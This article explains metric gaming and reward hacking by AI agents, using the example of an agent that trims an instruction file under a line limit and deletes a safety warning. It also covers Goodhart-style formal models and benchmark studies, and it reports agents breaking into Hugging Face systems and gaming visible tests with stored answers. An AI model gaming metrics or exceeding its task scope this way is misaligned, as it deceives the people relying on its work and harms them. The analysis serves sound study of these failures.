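# Metric gaming by AI agents: meeting a numeric target while destroying what it does not measure

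## Numeric targets for AI agents and what they leave out

Metric gaming means meeting a numeric target in a way that does not serve the purpose behind it. For example, a developer keeps a plain-text file of standing instructions for an AI coding assistant. The file has grown to 260 lines, and the assistant has begun to overlook some of them, so the developer tells it to bring the file under 200. The developer wants a file that the assistant will follow better, but measures only the number of lines. The assistant meets the target, but one of the lines it deletes is the project's only written warning against running the cleanup script during the billing export. Nobody has needed that warning for months, so probably nobody will notice it is gone until the two jobs next coincide.

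An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files and running commands, over many steps to complete a task that someone gave it. The *goal* is what the person setting the task wants, whether or not anyone has written it down or can measure it. In this case, the goal is something like "an assistant that keeps to the project's rules". A *proxy*, or metric, is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the line count. *Unmeasured value* is anything that matters to the goal but does not affect the proxy. The protection that the cleanup rule gave is unmeasured value, because the rule adds one line to the count, just as a blank line would.

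*Metric gaming* is improving or satisfying the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal, whether or not the agent recognises this. The term therefore does not imply bad faith. An agent that met the limit by removing seventy lines of duplicated advice would not be gaming the metric, because the cut would also serve the developer.

Gaming also differs from lying, because the agent does meet the target and the file really has fewer than 200 lines. A classic example is a Soviet magazine cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, about a factory that met its annual target for nails, which planners had set in tons, by making a single gigantic nail. In *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska note that the nail in the story is real and that no rule explicitly forbade it, but they still count it as gaming because it is plainly not what the planners intended.

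### The instruction file

The file in the example is an *instruction file*, a text file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads as standing guidance for a project. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the file exists because every session begins with a fresh context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The agent loses what it learned in earlier sessions unless something carries it over.

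People write most of the file, usually the project's developers, who share it through version control (the system that records changes to a project's files). An agent can draft a first version from the code and edit the file on request. Anthropic advises adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, when a code review catches something the agent should have known, when a developer retypes a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same context. A file that grows this way is largely a record of things that went wrong, so trimming it is risky because a line that looks trivial may have been added after a real problem.

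Claude Code loads the main file when a session starts, along with any instruction files in the directories above it. It loads files in subdirectories later, when the agent opens or edits something there. The main file therefore takes up room in every session, even when most of it is irrelevant to the work.

Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration" and says there is no guarantee of strict compliance, especially where they are vague or contradict each other. Blocking an action outright requires another mechanism, such as a permission setting or a hook, which is a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work regardless of what the model decides. Deleting the cleanup rule therefore only raises the risk of an accident, which the rule had reduced but not eliminated. The loss is hard to see partly because the agent may go for months without running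 the script at the wrong moment, with or without the rule.

Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because longer files use more context and reduce *adherence*, which is how reliably an agent follows the file. A file of 201 lines still loads in full, but the recommendation becomes a target once a developer turns it into a *line limit*, a maximum that the file must not exceed. This target is tempting because counting lines takes no judgement. Manheim (2018) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that people with poorly specified goals drift towards whatever is convenient to measure. His example is that counting the lines of code a programmer has written is easier than judging how well the code performs.

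Manheim also suggests that a metric that sets a standard to meet can do less harm than one that people try to maximise. This counts in favour of a line limit, since an agent gains nothing by cutting from 199 lines to 120. However, the developer's agent had already done its damage by the time it reached 199 lines.

### Goodhart's law

The general observation comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. In a paper on the subject at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* reports that Goodhart has called this a throwaway remark.

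*Goodhart's law* (2018) is a first-person account in Goodhart's voice, reposted without a source on a blog about central banking. It reports that each country targeted the measure of money with the steadiest link to incomes, and that the links broke down most badly for the targeted measures.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) goes back to a version he presented in Hungary in May 1974, and Manheim thinks Campbell stated the idea first. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

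The wording that people usually quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska note that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had published a version the year before.

The three statements are often treated as interchangeable, but their differences matter for the instruction file. Goodhart was describing a loss of information. Before anyone set a limit, a short file may well have been a sign that somebody looked after it, but once an agent has cut the file to fit, its length is little evidence of that. Strathern's sentence is also about the measure becoming less useful. Only Campbell's second clause covers the missing cleanup rule, because it is about harm to the thing being measured. *Goodhart's law* is now the name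 for the whole family of claims that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people or systems optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it, and the formal account builds on those.

AI researchers use two related terms. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. Metric gaming is roughly the case where the objective is a number. *Reward hacking* comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to get a high score that bypasses the intended task. In the strict sense, the proxy is the training signal itself, but many writers now use the term for any agent that cheats on a check.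 The agent that shortened the instruction file received no reward for meeting the limit, which was only a sentence in a request, so this is metric gaming but not reward hacking in the strict sense. Earlier reward hacking may still have helped shape the agent.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

All that a reviewer sees is a shorter file without the cleanup rule. At least three different histories could lie behind it.

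The agent may not have been able to tell how important the line was. A rule about indentation applies to every edit and shows in every file, while the cleanup rule applies perhaps twice a year and leaves no trace in the code. An agent that judges rules by how often they come up, or by how well they fit what the code shows, will rank the indentation rule above the more important cleanup rule. The checkup that Anthropic builds into Claude Code proposes cutting what the agent can derive from the code, such as directory layouts and dependency lists, and keeping pitfalls, rationale and unusual conventions. But a prohibition with no explanation is hard to recognise as a pitfall. The remedy is to give the agent the missing information, either with a *reason note* (a short record, beside the rule, of the failure that led to it) or with a list of what has to stay.

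Another possibility is that the agent's training rewarded passing checks. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that laboratories use reinforcement learning to push current models towards imperfect numbers such as user approval, task-completion rates and benchmark scores, and that this produces cheating, obfuscation and flattery. The article is an opinion piece with no experiment, and Acemoglu presents part of the mechanism as a suspicion. If he is right, explaining the cleanup rule may not be enough, because the agent has learned to stop when the check passes and the check measures only length.

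The developer cannot retrain the model, and Acemoglu's own remedies (simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains) are for the laboratories to adopt. However, the developer can change the check. If the task counts as finished only when the file is under 200 lines and still contains the cleanup rule, an agent that works to the check has to keep the rule to finish. The developer can also do some of the checking with a *held-out test*, which the agent cannot see or optimise against while it works.

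The most troubling explanation is that the agent recognised that the cut defeated the purpose and made it anyway. Agents have done this in at least one setting far from file editing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Acemoglu quotes one justification from their reasoning logs, which the evaluation organisation METR had examined. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu adds that Anthropic attributed security breaches by its own models to "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. The OpenAI logs show that an agent can recognise a problem and proceed, but not that agents trimming text files reason this way.

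Further explanation is unlikely to help such an agent, because it already has the relevant fact. It needs a permission setting or hook that blocks the edit, and a person who checks the result before accepting it. It is also worth trying a request that lets the agent stop and report that it cannot get below 214 lines without cutting something important. This would remove a reason the agent gave in the log for continuing, that the task was impossible. It is unclear whether this option would have changed anything in the Hugging Face case.

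The last two causes could be seen as one. Acemoglu treats the Hugging Face log as a product of training on narrow metrics, and the distinction may not matter much to a laboratory deciding how to train its next model. It matters more to the developer, who has only the request, the check and the permissions to work with. The developer can begin to tell the causes apart by restoring the file, writing the reason next to the rule and running the task again. If the rule survives, ignorance was probably the cause. If it disappears again, the agent's reasoning log, where the developer can read one, may show whether the agent noticed what it was doing, though the absence of such a remark does not settle the question. A single rerun is weak evidence in any case, and researchers have had to measure how often agents game their targets.

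### People given the same number

A careful colleague given the same request would often do less damage. She may remember the night the cleanup script collided with the billing export. If she doesn't, she can notice that the rule is oddly specific, suspect there is a reason for it and take a minute to ask someone. She also expects to still be working on the project next month, when the consequences appear. This seems plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what people know, not on an experiment that gave people and agents the same file and limit.

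The contrast between what an agent knows and what a human colleague knows fails in some ordinary situations. Anthropic tells developers to write down whatever a new teammate would need to know, which implies that a competent person in their first week lacks the same knowledge the agent lacks. The newcomer's remaining advantage is a readiness to ask, and a developer can instruct an agent to ask. An agent that has searched the project's whole change history may even know more about an old rule than a colleague who has forgotten it.

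The contrast breaks down further under pressure. Almost thirty years after Strathern wrote about British universities, HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics there managing their publication portfolios, bargaining over promotion criteria and optimising their teaching indicators, some of them to survive in a demanding system. Good institutions don't prevent this either. The UK usually scores well in international assessments of how governments manage public money, yet in more than a hundred interviews Hood and Piotrowska found that British officials moved spending between categories to make the figures look better, mostly to benefit their organisations or policies and not for clear personal gain.

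These people had context and memory and could have asked questions, but they had reasons to game the numbers. Campbell gives harsher examples. American police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved treated burglars more leniently if they confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors paid according to pupils' test scores taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. When this came out, the contractors replied that everyone had agreed that the goal was a higher score on that test.

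## Why pushing a number damages what it does not count

The Texarkana contractors were probably right that everyone had agreed on the test score. But raising an agreed number can damage things that nobody mentioned when they agreed on it, even when the contractor is honest and the agent is well trained. Economists and AI researchers have used simple mathematical models to explain how this damage happens and when it doesn't. Knowing when it doesn't happen matters just as much to a developer who only wants a shorter instruction file.

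### Four ways for a number and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four kinds. They call the goal G and the metric M, and first consider someone who keeps only the options that score above a threshold on M. In the instruction file example, M is shortness, which increases as the file loses lines, and G is how well the file guides the agent.

In the *regressional* kind, the metric M is the goal G plus random noise, so picking the highest M selects partly for G and partly for luck. Suppose a developer has an agent write twenty shortened versions of the file and keeps the shortest. Some of its shortness comes from good editing and some from accidents, such as a paragraph the agent forgot to copy across. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a version that is two points above average on M will typically be only one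 point above average on G. The shortest version is still the best bet, but it is not as good as it looks, and the same is true of the top scorer on any inexact metric.

The reassuring part depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that when they are more common, very strong selection stops helping, and when they are more common still, selecting harder lowers the expected value of the goal. A version that is short because the agent dropped half the file is an extreme error, and asking for two hundred versions instead of twenty makes it more likely that the agent will produce one and that it will be selected.

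*Extremal* failure happens when the metric is pushed outside the range in which anyone has checked its relationship to the goal. Sometimes the developer has overlooked an error term. The true relationship is M = G + G′, where G′ is too small to notice in the ordinary range but large outside it. A developer who saw the agent improve when the file went from 400 lines to 350, and again at 300, may conclude that every deleted line helps equally, when the benefit may have been shrinking all along. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some value a, so that G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is higher. If a 260-line file contains seventy lines of duplicated advice, the first seventy cuts can be harmless, but the seventy-first has to remove something that appears nowhere else, so y is lower than x.

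*Causal* failure happens when someone intervenes in the system instead of only choosing among options. The formulas here describe setting one variable to a chosen value and checking which causal links remain. The crudest intervention sets the metric M directly. For example, a developer might run a script that strips out line breaks, which makes the file shorter without improving its guidance.

Another intervention controls a step between the goal and the metric. Developers tend to add a line to the file after each mistake, so a well-guided agent makes fewer mistakes and tends to have a short file. If the developer bans additions, the file stays short however many mistakes the agent makes. A company can also intervene on a cause that the goal and the metric share. Careful upkeep produces both short files and good guidance, so the company might order monthly upkeep on every project. That probably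 helps, but afterwards length is a much weaker sign of which projects have good guidance, and shortening files further may achieve little.

In the *adversarial* kind, someone with different aims responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the *cobra effect*, named after a perhaps untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The agent's new goal is its old one plus the metric (G_new = G_old + M). The agent then raises M by changing something that the person who set the metric had treated as fixed. A developer who counts lines assumes that lines have a normal length, but an agent can join five rules into one very long line.

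One form of the adversarial kind has been connected to Campbell's law. The first person's metric is her goal plus an error, M₁ = G₁ + X. The second person selects on his own goal multiplied by the same error, M₂ = G₂ × X, so her selection favours his aims without her noticing. For example, a colleague who knows that the developer will cut the longest sections can write his team's preferences as one-line rules so that they survive.

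These failures often occur together, and their importance depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. But the models contain only a goal and a metric, with nothing to represent the cleanup rule. They therefore explain how a line count stops being informative better than what happens to the things the count leaves out.

### Where the uncounted things go

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a different model, which explicitly includes what the score leaves out. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but an agent's score counts only some of them. Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, and each has a minimum level. The agent's score rises with each counted attribute, and the agent raises the score as high as it can.

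Under these assumptions, if the process ever settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The agent could then lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on a counted attribute. The new state would be possible and have a higher score, so the process would not have settled. The agent lowers uncounted attributes to free resources that can raise the score, even if it has nothing against those attributes.

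Suppose the limited resource is space in an instruction file, which has room for exactly 100 lines divided between four topics: a lines on code style, b on test commands, c on known pitfalls and d on release rules. The first few lines on a topic usually help the most, so let the file's value (its utility) be √a + √b + √c + √d. If the developer judges the file with a quiz that covers only style and test commands, the proxy is √a + √b, and an agent starts moving lines from the last two topics to the first two.

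| Lines on each counted topic (a, b) | Lines on each uncounted topic (c, d) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.32 | 18.97 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.65 | 18.97 |
| 45 | 5 | 13.42 | 17.89 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. Utility rises at first and then falls. The early rise occurs because the file began with too little on style and test commands. By the third row, the proxy has doubled, but utility is back to its starting value. Almost two-thirds of the fall from the peak comes in the last step, when the agent deletes the last five remaining lines on pitfalls and the last five on releases.

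A developer who checked at the second row would find a better quiz score and a better file, and might reasonably let the agent continue. But the early gain shows only that the file started out unbalanced, so it can't be used to predict the harm from the next fifty lines. Trained systems have followed similar curves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites two sets of experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

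Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can put only two of these in the score. Their choice affects what happens along the way, but for every pair, optimising the score eventually leaves total utility below where it started.

The possible damage depends on the floors, meaning how low each uncounted attribute can fall. In the four-topic file the floor is zero lines, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching it may not be a mistake, since an uncounted attribute may be worth less than what replaces it. Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person can end up worse off without limit. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is usual when each extra unit of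 something is worth less than the last. At least one uncounted attribute must also be able to fall very low. A topic can't have fewer than zero lines, so the loss within the file is limited. But deleting a line can also cause losses outside the file, and a corrupted billing export that the line would have prevented could easily cost more than the whole file is worth. A list of protected components is meant to raise the floors, so that the agent has to keep some lines on pitfalls.

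A proxy can do damage even when it leaves nothing out, because its score can rise with every attribute and still get the exchange rates between them wrong. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objected to the original model, arguing that researchers should also study proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues did so and proved that some such proxy leads to the worst outcome on the frontier, which is the set of states where nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

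For example, suppose the score for the four-topic file is 2a + b + c + d, which counts every topic and only doubles the weight of style. The file with the highest score has 100 lines on style and nothing else. Its utility is 10, lower than the 14.14 that came from ignoring two topics. So adding the cleanup rule to a points system would not necessarily protect the rule, because an agent can still break it to gain enough points elsewhere.

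### Attention is limited too

An agent shortening a file to meet a line limit also has a limited number of steps. It can use them to cut lines or to search the project's history for the reason behind a strange rule, but only cutting lines lowers the count.

Economists studied this problem before AI researchers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test. The standard theory of the time included only one task, so the problem the critics feared could not arise in it.

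Their model has a worker who divides effort between tasks and an employer who can measure only some of the results. Suppose that there are two tasks, and that the employer can measure the first perfectly and the second not at all. If it is best for the worker to put some effort into both, the best bonus rate on the first task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If extra effort is worth 10 on both tasks and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best bonus rate is 4, compared with 10 if the measured task were the only one. The employer pays less than the measured work is worth because a higher bonus pulls effort away from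 the other task.

Pressure on a number does harm when the counted and uncounted tasks compete. When the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than in the one-task theory. This can happen with instruction files, where removing duplicates may make it easier to notice that two rules contradict each other. In that case, some pressure on length also improves what the count misses.

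Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A client can measure a home-improvement contractor's punctuality but not his care. They assume that the job is worthless without care, that the contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, and that he will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all of his attention to punctuality, so a fixed wage is better, even if he doesn't mind risk. The last assumption matters because a contractor who did nothing without a bonus would need some incentive.

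An AI agent earns no bonus for shortening a file, so the model has to be adapted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) does this by giving the agent a fixed budget of effort to spread over several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to what the person wants. If the person gives a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as though its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. For a dimension outside the evaluation, r is 0, so only (1 − λ)w is left. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never get more than their ideal share of effort, and that they get less whenever every dimension gets some effort.

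They present this as a structural result that no training method can remove, which is true of the model but doesn't show how large the shortfall is. The four-topic file gives an idea of the size. If its 100 lines are the effort budget, every w and r is 1, and λ is one half, the agent gives full weight to style and test commands and half weight to the other topics. Its best split is then 40, 40, 10 and 10, the third row of the table, with a utility of 18.97, well above the 14.14 in the bottom row. An agent that gives pitfalls half the weight it should will cut that topic too far but won't empty it, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the agent gives the topic no weight and it goes to zero.

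For a developer, a weaker incentive could mean asking for "about 200 lines, if you can do it without losing anything" instead of "under 200, whatever it takes". Neither paper tests prompts, so it is only a guess that softer wording lowers λ. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that when employers can't measure performance well, they can restrict what the worker is allowed to do in place of using incentives. A developer could similarly forbid the agent to touch certain lines, which depends less on wording.

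### Looking for a number that is safe to push

A developer might accept that line counts are crude and look for something better. How good would the number have to be? Skalse and colleagues compare *policies*, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A proxy and a true goal are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

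J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total score that a policy earns. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true goal.

The line count fails this test. A 199-line file without the cleanup rule scores better than a 200-line file with it, but the developer would prefer the 200-line file.

Some proxies leave things out without reversing the owner's preferences. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If its score covers only the attic and the bedroom, no preference is reversed, because the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room that counts. If the score covers only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. Roughly, a score can leave things out safely as long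 as all of them together matter less than any single thing it includes. This rule of thumb fits instruction files badly, because one omitted warning can matter more than fifty saved lines.

Their main theorem is that such exceptions disappear when the agent has enough freedom. Suppose that the available policies include one policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities (in mathematical terms, the set of policies contains an open set). Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. So no simplification of the true goal is both safe and useful. This remains true if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only those that are almost free of randomness, because each of these sets still contains some policy together with all its slight variations.

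One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The total score is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so every score has a single direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the goal have different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the goal. That change is possible when the set of policies has room to move in every direction.

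The result changes when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Some imperfect proxy is then unhackable, provided that the action frequencies of the listed policies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem needs this extra condition. There are only finitely many ways to delete lines from a 260-line file, but the theorem establishes only that some safe proxy exists, and the two files above show that the line count is not a safe one. A language model also chooses its output partly at random, which puts a coding agent closer to the case with no exceptions.

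Even a highly accurate proxy can lead to disaster. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy can match human values exactly on the other three settings but give the collision the highest score, so an optimiser picks the collision. They prove that in a continuous world, some disastrous proxy will pass any accuracy test that doesn't require perfection. They build one by adding a very thin spike of false value at the worst possible state. They also say that this proxy is not very natural, and that they have shown only that disastrous proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

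The same caution applies to Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability, which they call arguably too strict because it counts any reversal, including ones no agent would ever encounter. A proxy that is hackable by this definition may never lead to any hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is formally hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, the agent in the table is not hacking until it goes past the third row. This is closer to what most developers care about, but it can be too lenient. If the agent follows the shortened file much better than the old one, the shortened file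 may count as an improvement even without the cleanup rule, although a short file that kept the rule was also available.

### When a number does no harm

These models assume that the agent optimizes the metric hard and that there is a real conflict between what the metric measures and what it leaves out. Ordinary tasks often lack one or the other of these conditions.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often the true reward rises and then falls in examples not designed to produce that pattern. The researchers generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each one a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which they call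 "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for coding agents, but it does suggest that optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. Hand-built proxies may do worse. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others in which such proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

A proxy is harmless while the agent can meet it by using only spare resources. The 260-line file has seventy duplicated lines, so the agent can get it under 200 by deleting duplicates. If it had only twenty, the agent would also have to delete or compress forty-one useful lines, and the limit would conflict with the file's purpose. So the same limit can be safe for one project and destructive for another, and a developer who hasn't read the file doesn't know which case applies.

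Weak pressure also helps, and a ceiling is weaker than an open-ended request to make the file as short as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the score covers the attributes that matter most to the person at the start, relative to the resources they use, then small enough improvements in the score are improvements for the person too. In the four-topic file, this holds for the first lines the agent moves. The person has to stop the agent or change the score before moving more lines does more harm than good, so they need to know roughly where that point is. An agent that stops too early, at 15 lines on each counted topic, misses the peak at 25.

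The third protection is to limit what the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law. A very capable agent can cause a catastrophe by pursuing an imperfect proxy, but if its capabilities are constrained enough, there is a proxy that leaves people better off than they are now. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a simpler version in which the agent may not change any uncounted attribute, so every gain in a suitable score is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the uncounted attributes, and nobody had listed the cleanup rule.

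The agent could have deleted the cleanup rule even with all this slack. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee about small steps holds only for an *efficient* agent, one that never sacrifices more than it needs to for a given score. Without that assumption, an agent can destroy something large for a tiny gain, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. A coding agent that deletes the cleanup rule while duplicated lines remain is inefficient. It could have deleted a duplicated line instead, but the count gave it no reason to.

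## What studies of coding agents have found

Most research on agents that meet a numeric target but miss its purpose concerns code, because researchers can write a second set of checks for code and hide it from the agent. None of the studies described here asked an agent to shorten a file or meet a line limit, so they are only indirect evidence about the cleanup rule. But they measure how far real agents' scores diverge from what people wanted, which the mathematical models can't do.

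### Tests the agent could see

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each program, the agent received a specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. It could revise its program and rerun those tests over many steps. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires the software to handle such combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

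The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. In one database run, the agent passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. It had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share what they needed to answer a query that combined features.

Across about 2,000 runs, agents in most settings came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the job. The 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible feature interactions growing much faster than the number of single-feature tests. Length accounts for only about a fifth of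 the variation (R² = 0.21). A 260-line text file is tiny by this standard, so the risk may be lower there, if the pattern applies to text at all.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. They scored almost the same as weaker models on the visible tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have had little reason to pay for a stronger model.

The researchers also varied the search strategy, the outer program that repeatedly prompts an agent for attempts and selects which one to build on. One strategy branches out from the best-scoring attempt, a second improves a single version step by step, and a third does the same but keeps the best version so far. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Branching gave OpenAI's Codex its best results on the held-out tests, but gave OpenCode, an open-source agent, its largest gap. More steps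 did not reliably close the gap, and among the worst runs it often widened.

In one case, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another attempt in the same run only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. The search strategy discarded the real compiler and chose the lookup program because it had the higher visible score. A developer who asks for several shortened files and automatically takes the shortest uses the same kind of rule.

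Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly tries to make features work together and fails also produces a gap, and a program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero because it fails both sets of tests. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Missed edge cases and features that didn't work together were much more common. The gap is therefore good evidence that visible scores overstate quality, but it doesn't reliably show why.

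People supervising an agent can miss things in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed against a standard suite of over 900 test programs, under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The standard suite had only checked that correct programs ran. About half of the held-out tests came from that same suite, so the gap on tests that were new to the compiler was probably wider. Tests could miss violations of the cleanup rule for the same reason, because that rule also specifies what must not happen.

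In an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. The agents could see and keep improving each kernel's speed on its own, but the hidden measure was the speed of a full training run that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel got faster but the training run either got no faster or broke. The gap between visible and hidden success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. However, a real improvement could also count as hacking if the kernel took up little of the run's total time.

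*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend with a similar test. An automated process repeatedly rewrote the software around a model and selected versions by a numeric grade. Reward hacking declined from earlier versions to later ones on 38 kernel cases not used in the grade, although this selection could easily have favoured agents that inflate their scores. The sample is small and comes from one line of agents, but the result is a reason not to assume that selecting on a number always increases gaming.

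### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

Project maintainers care about things that are hard to test, so even hidden tests can miss them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to resolve real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores each change with automated tests. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

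The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. To avoid counting this level of disagreement against the agents, METR divides each acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

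The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the problem even though they passed the tests. The proportions varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed only slightly more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

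The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes.

In a smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes that METR then checked by hand was ready to merge. This result is not directly comparable with that of the later review because the tasks were much harder. The human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later review.

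### Decline that the tests do not show

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured some of the qualities maintainers complain about. They gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage the requirements grew and the agent had to extend its own earlier code. The agent never saw the tests or the quality measures, so any decline in quality was not an attempt to game the tests or measures.

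*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most tangled functions. Each function gets a mass,

mass = CC × √SLOC,

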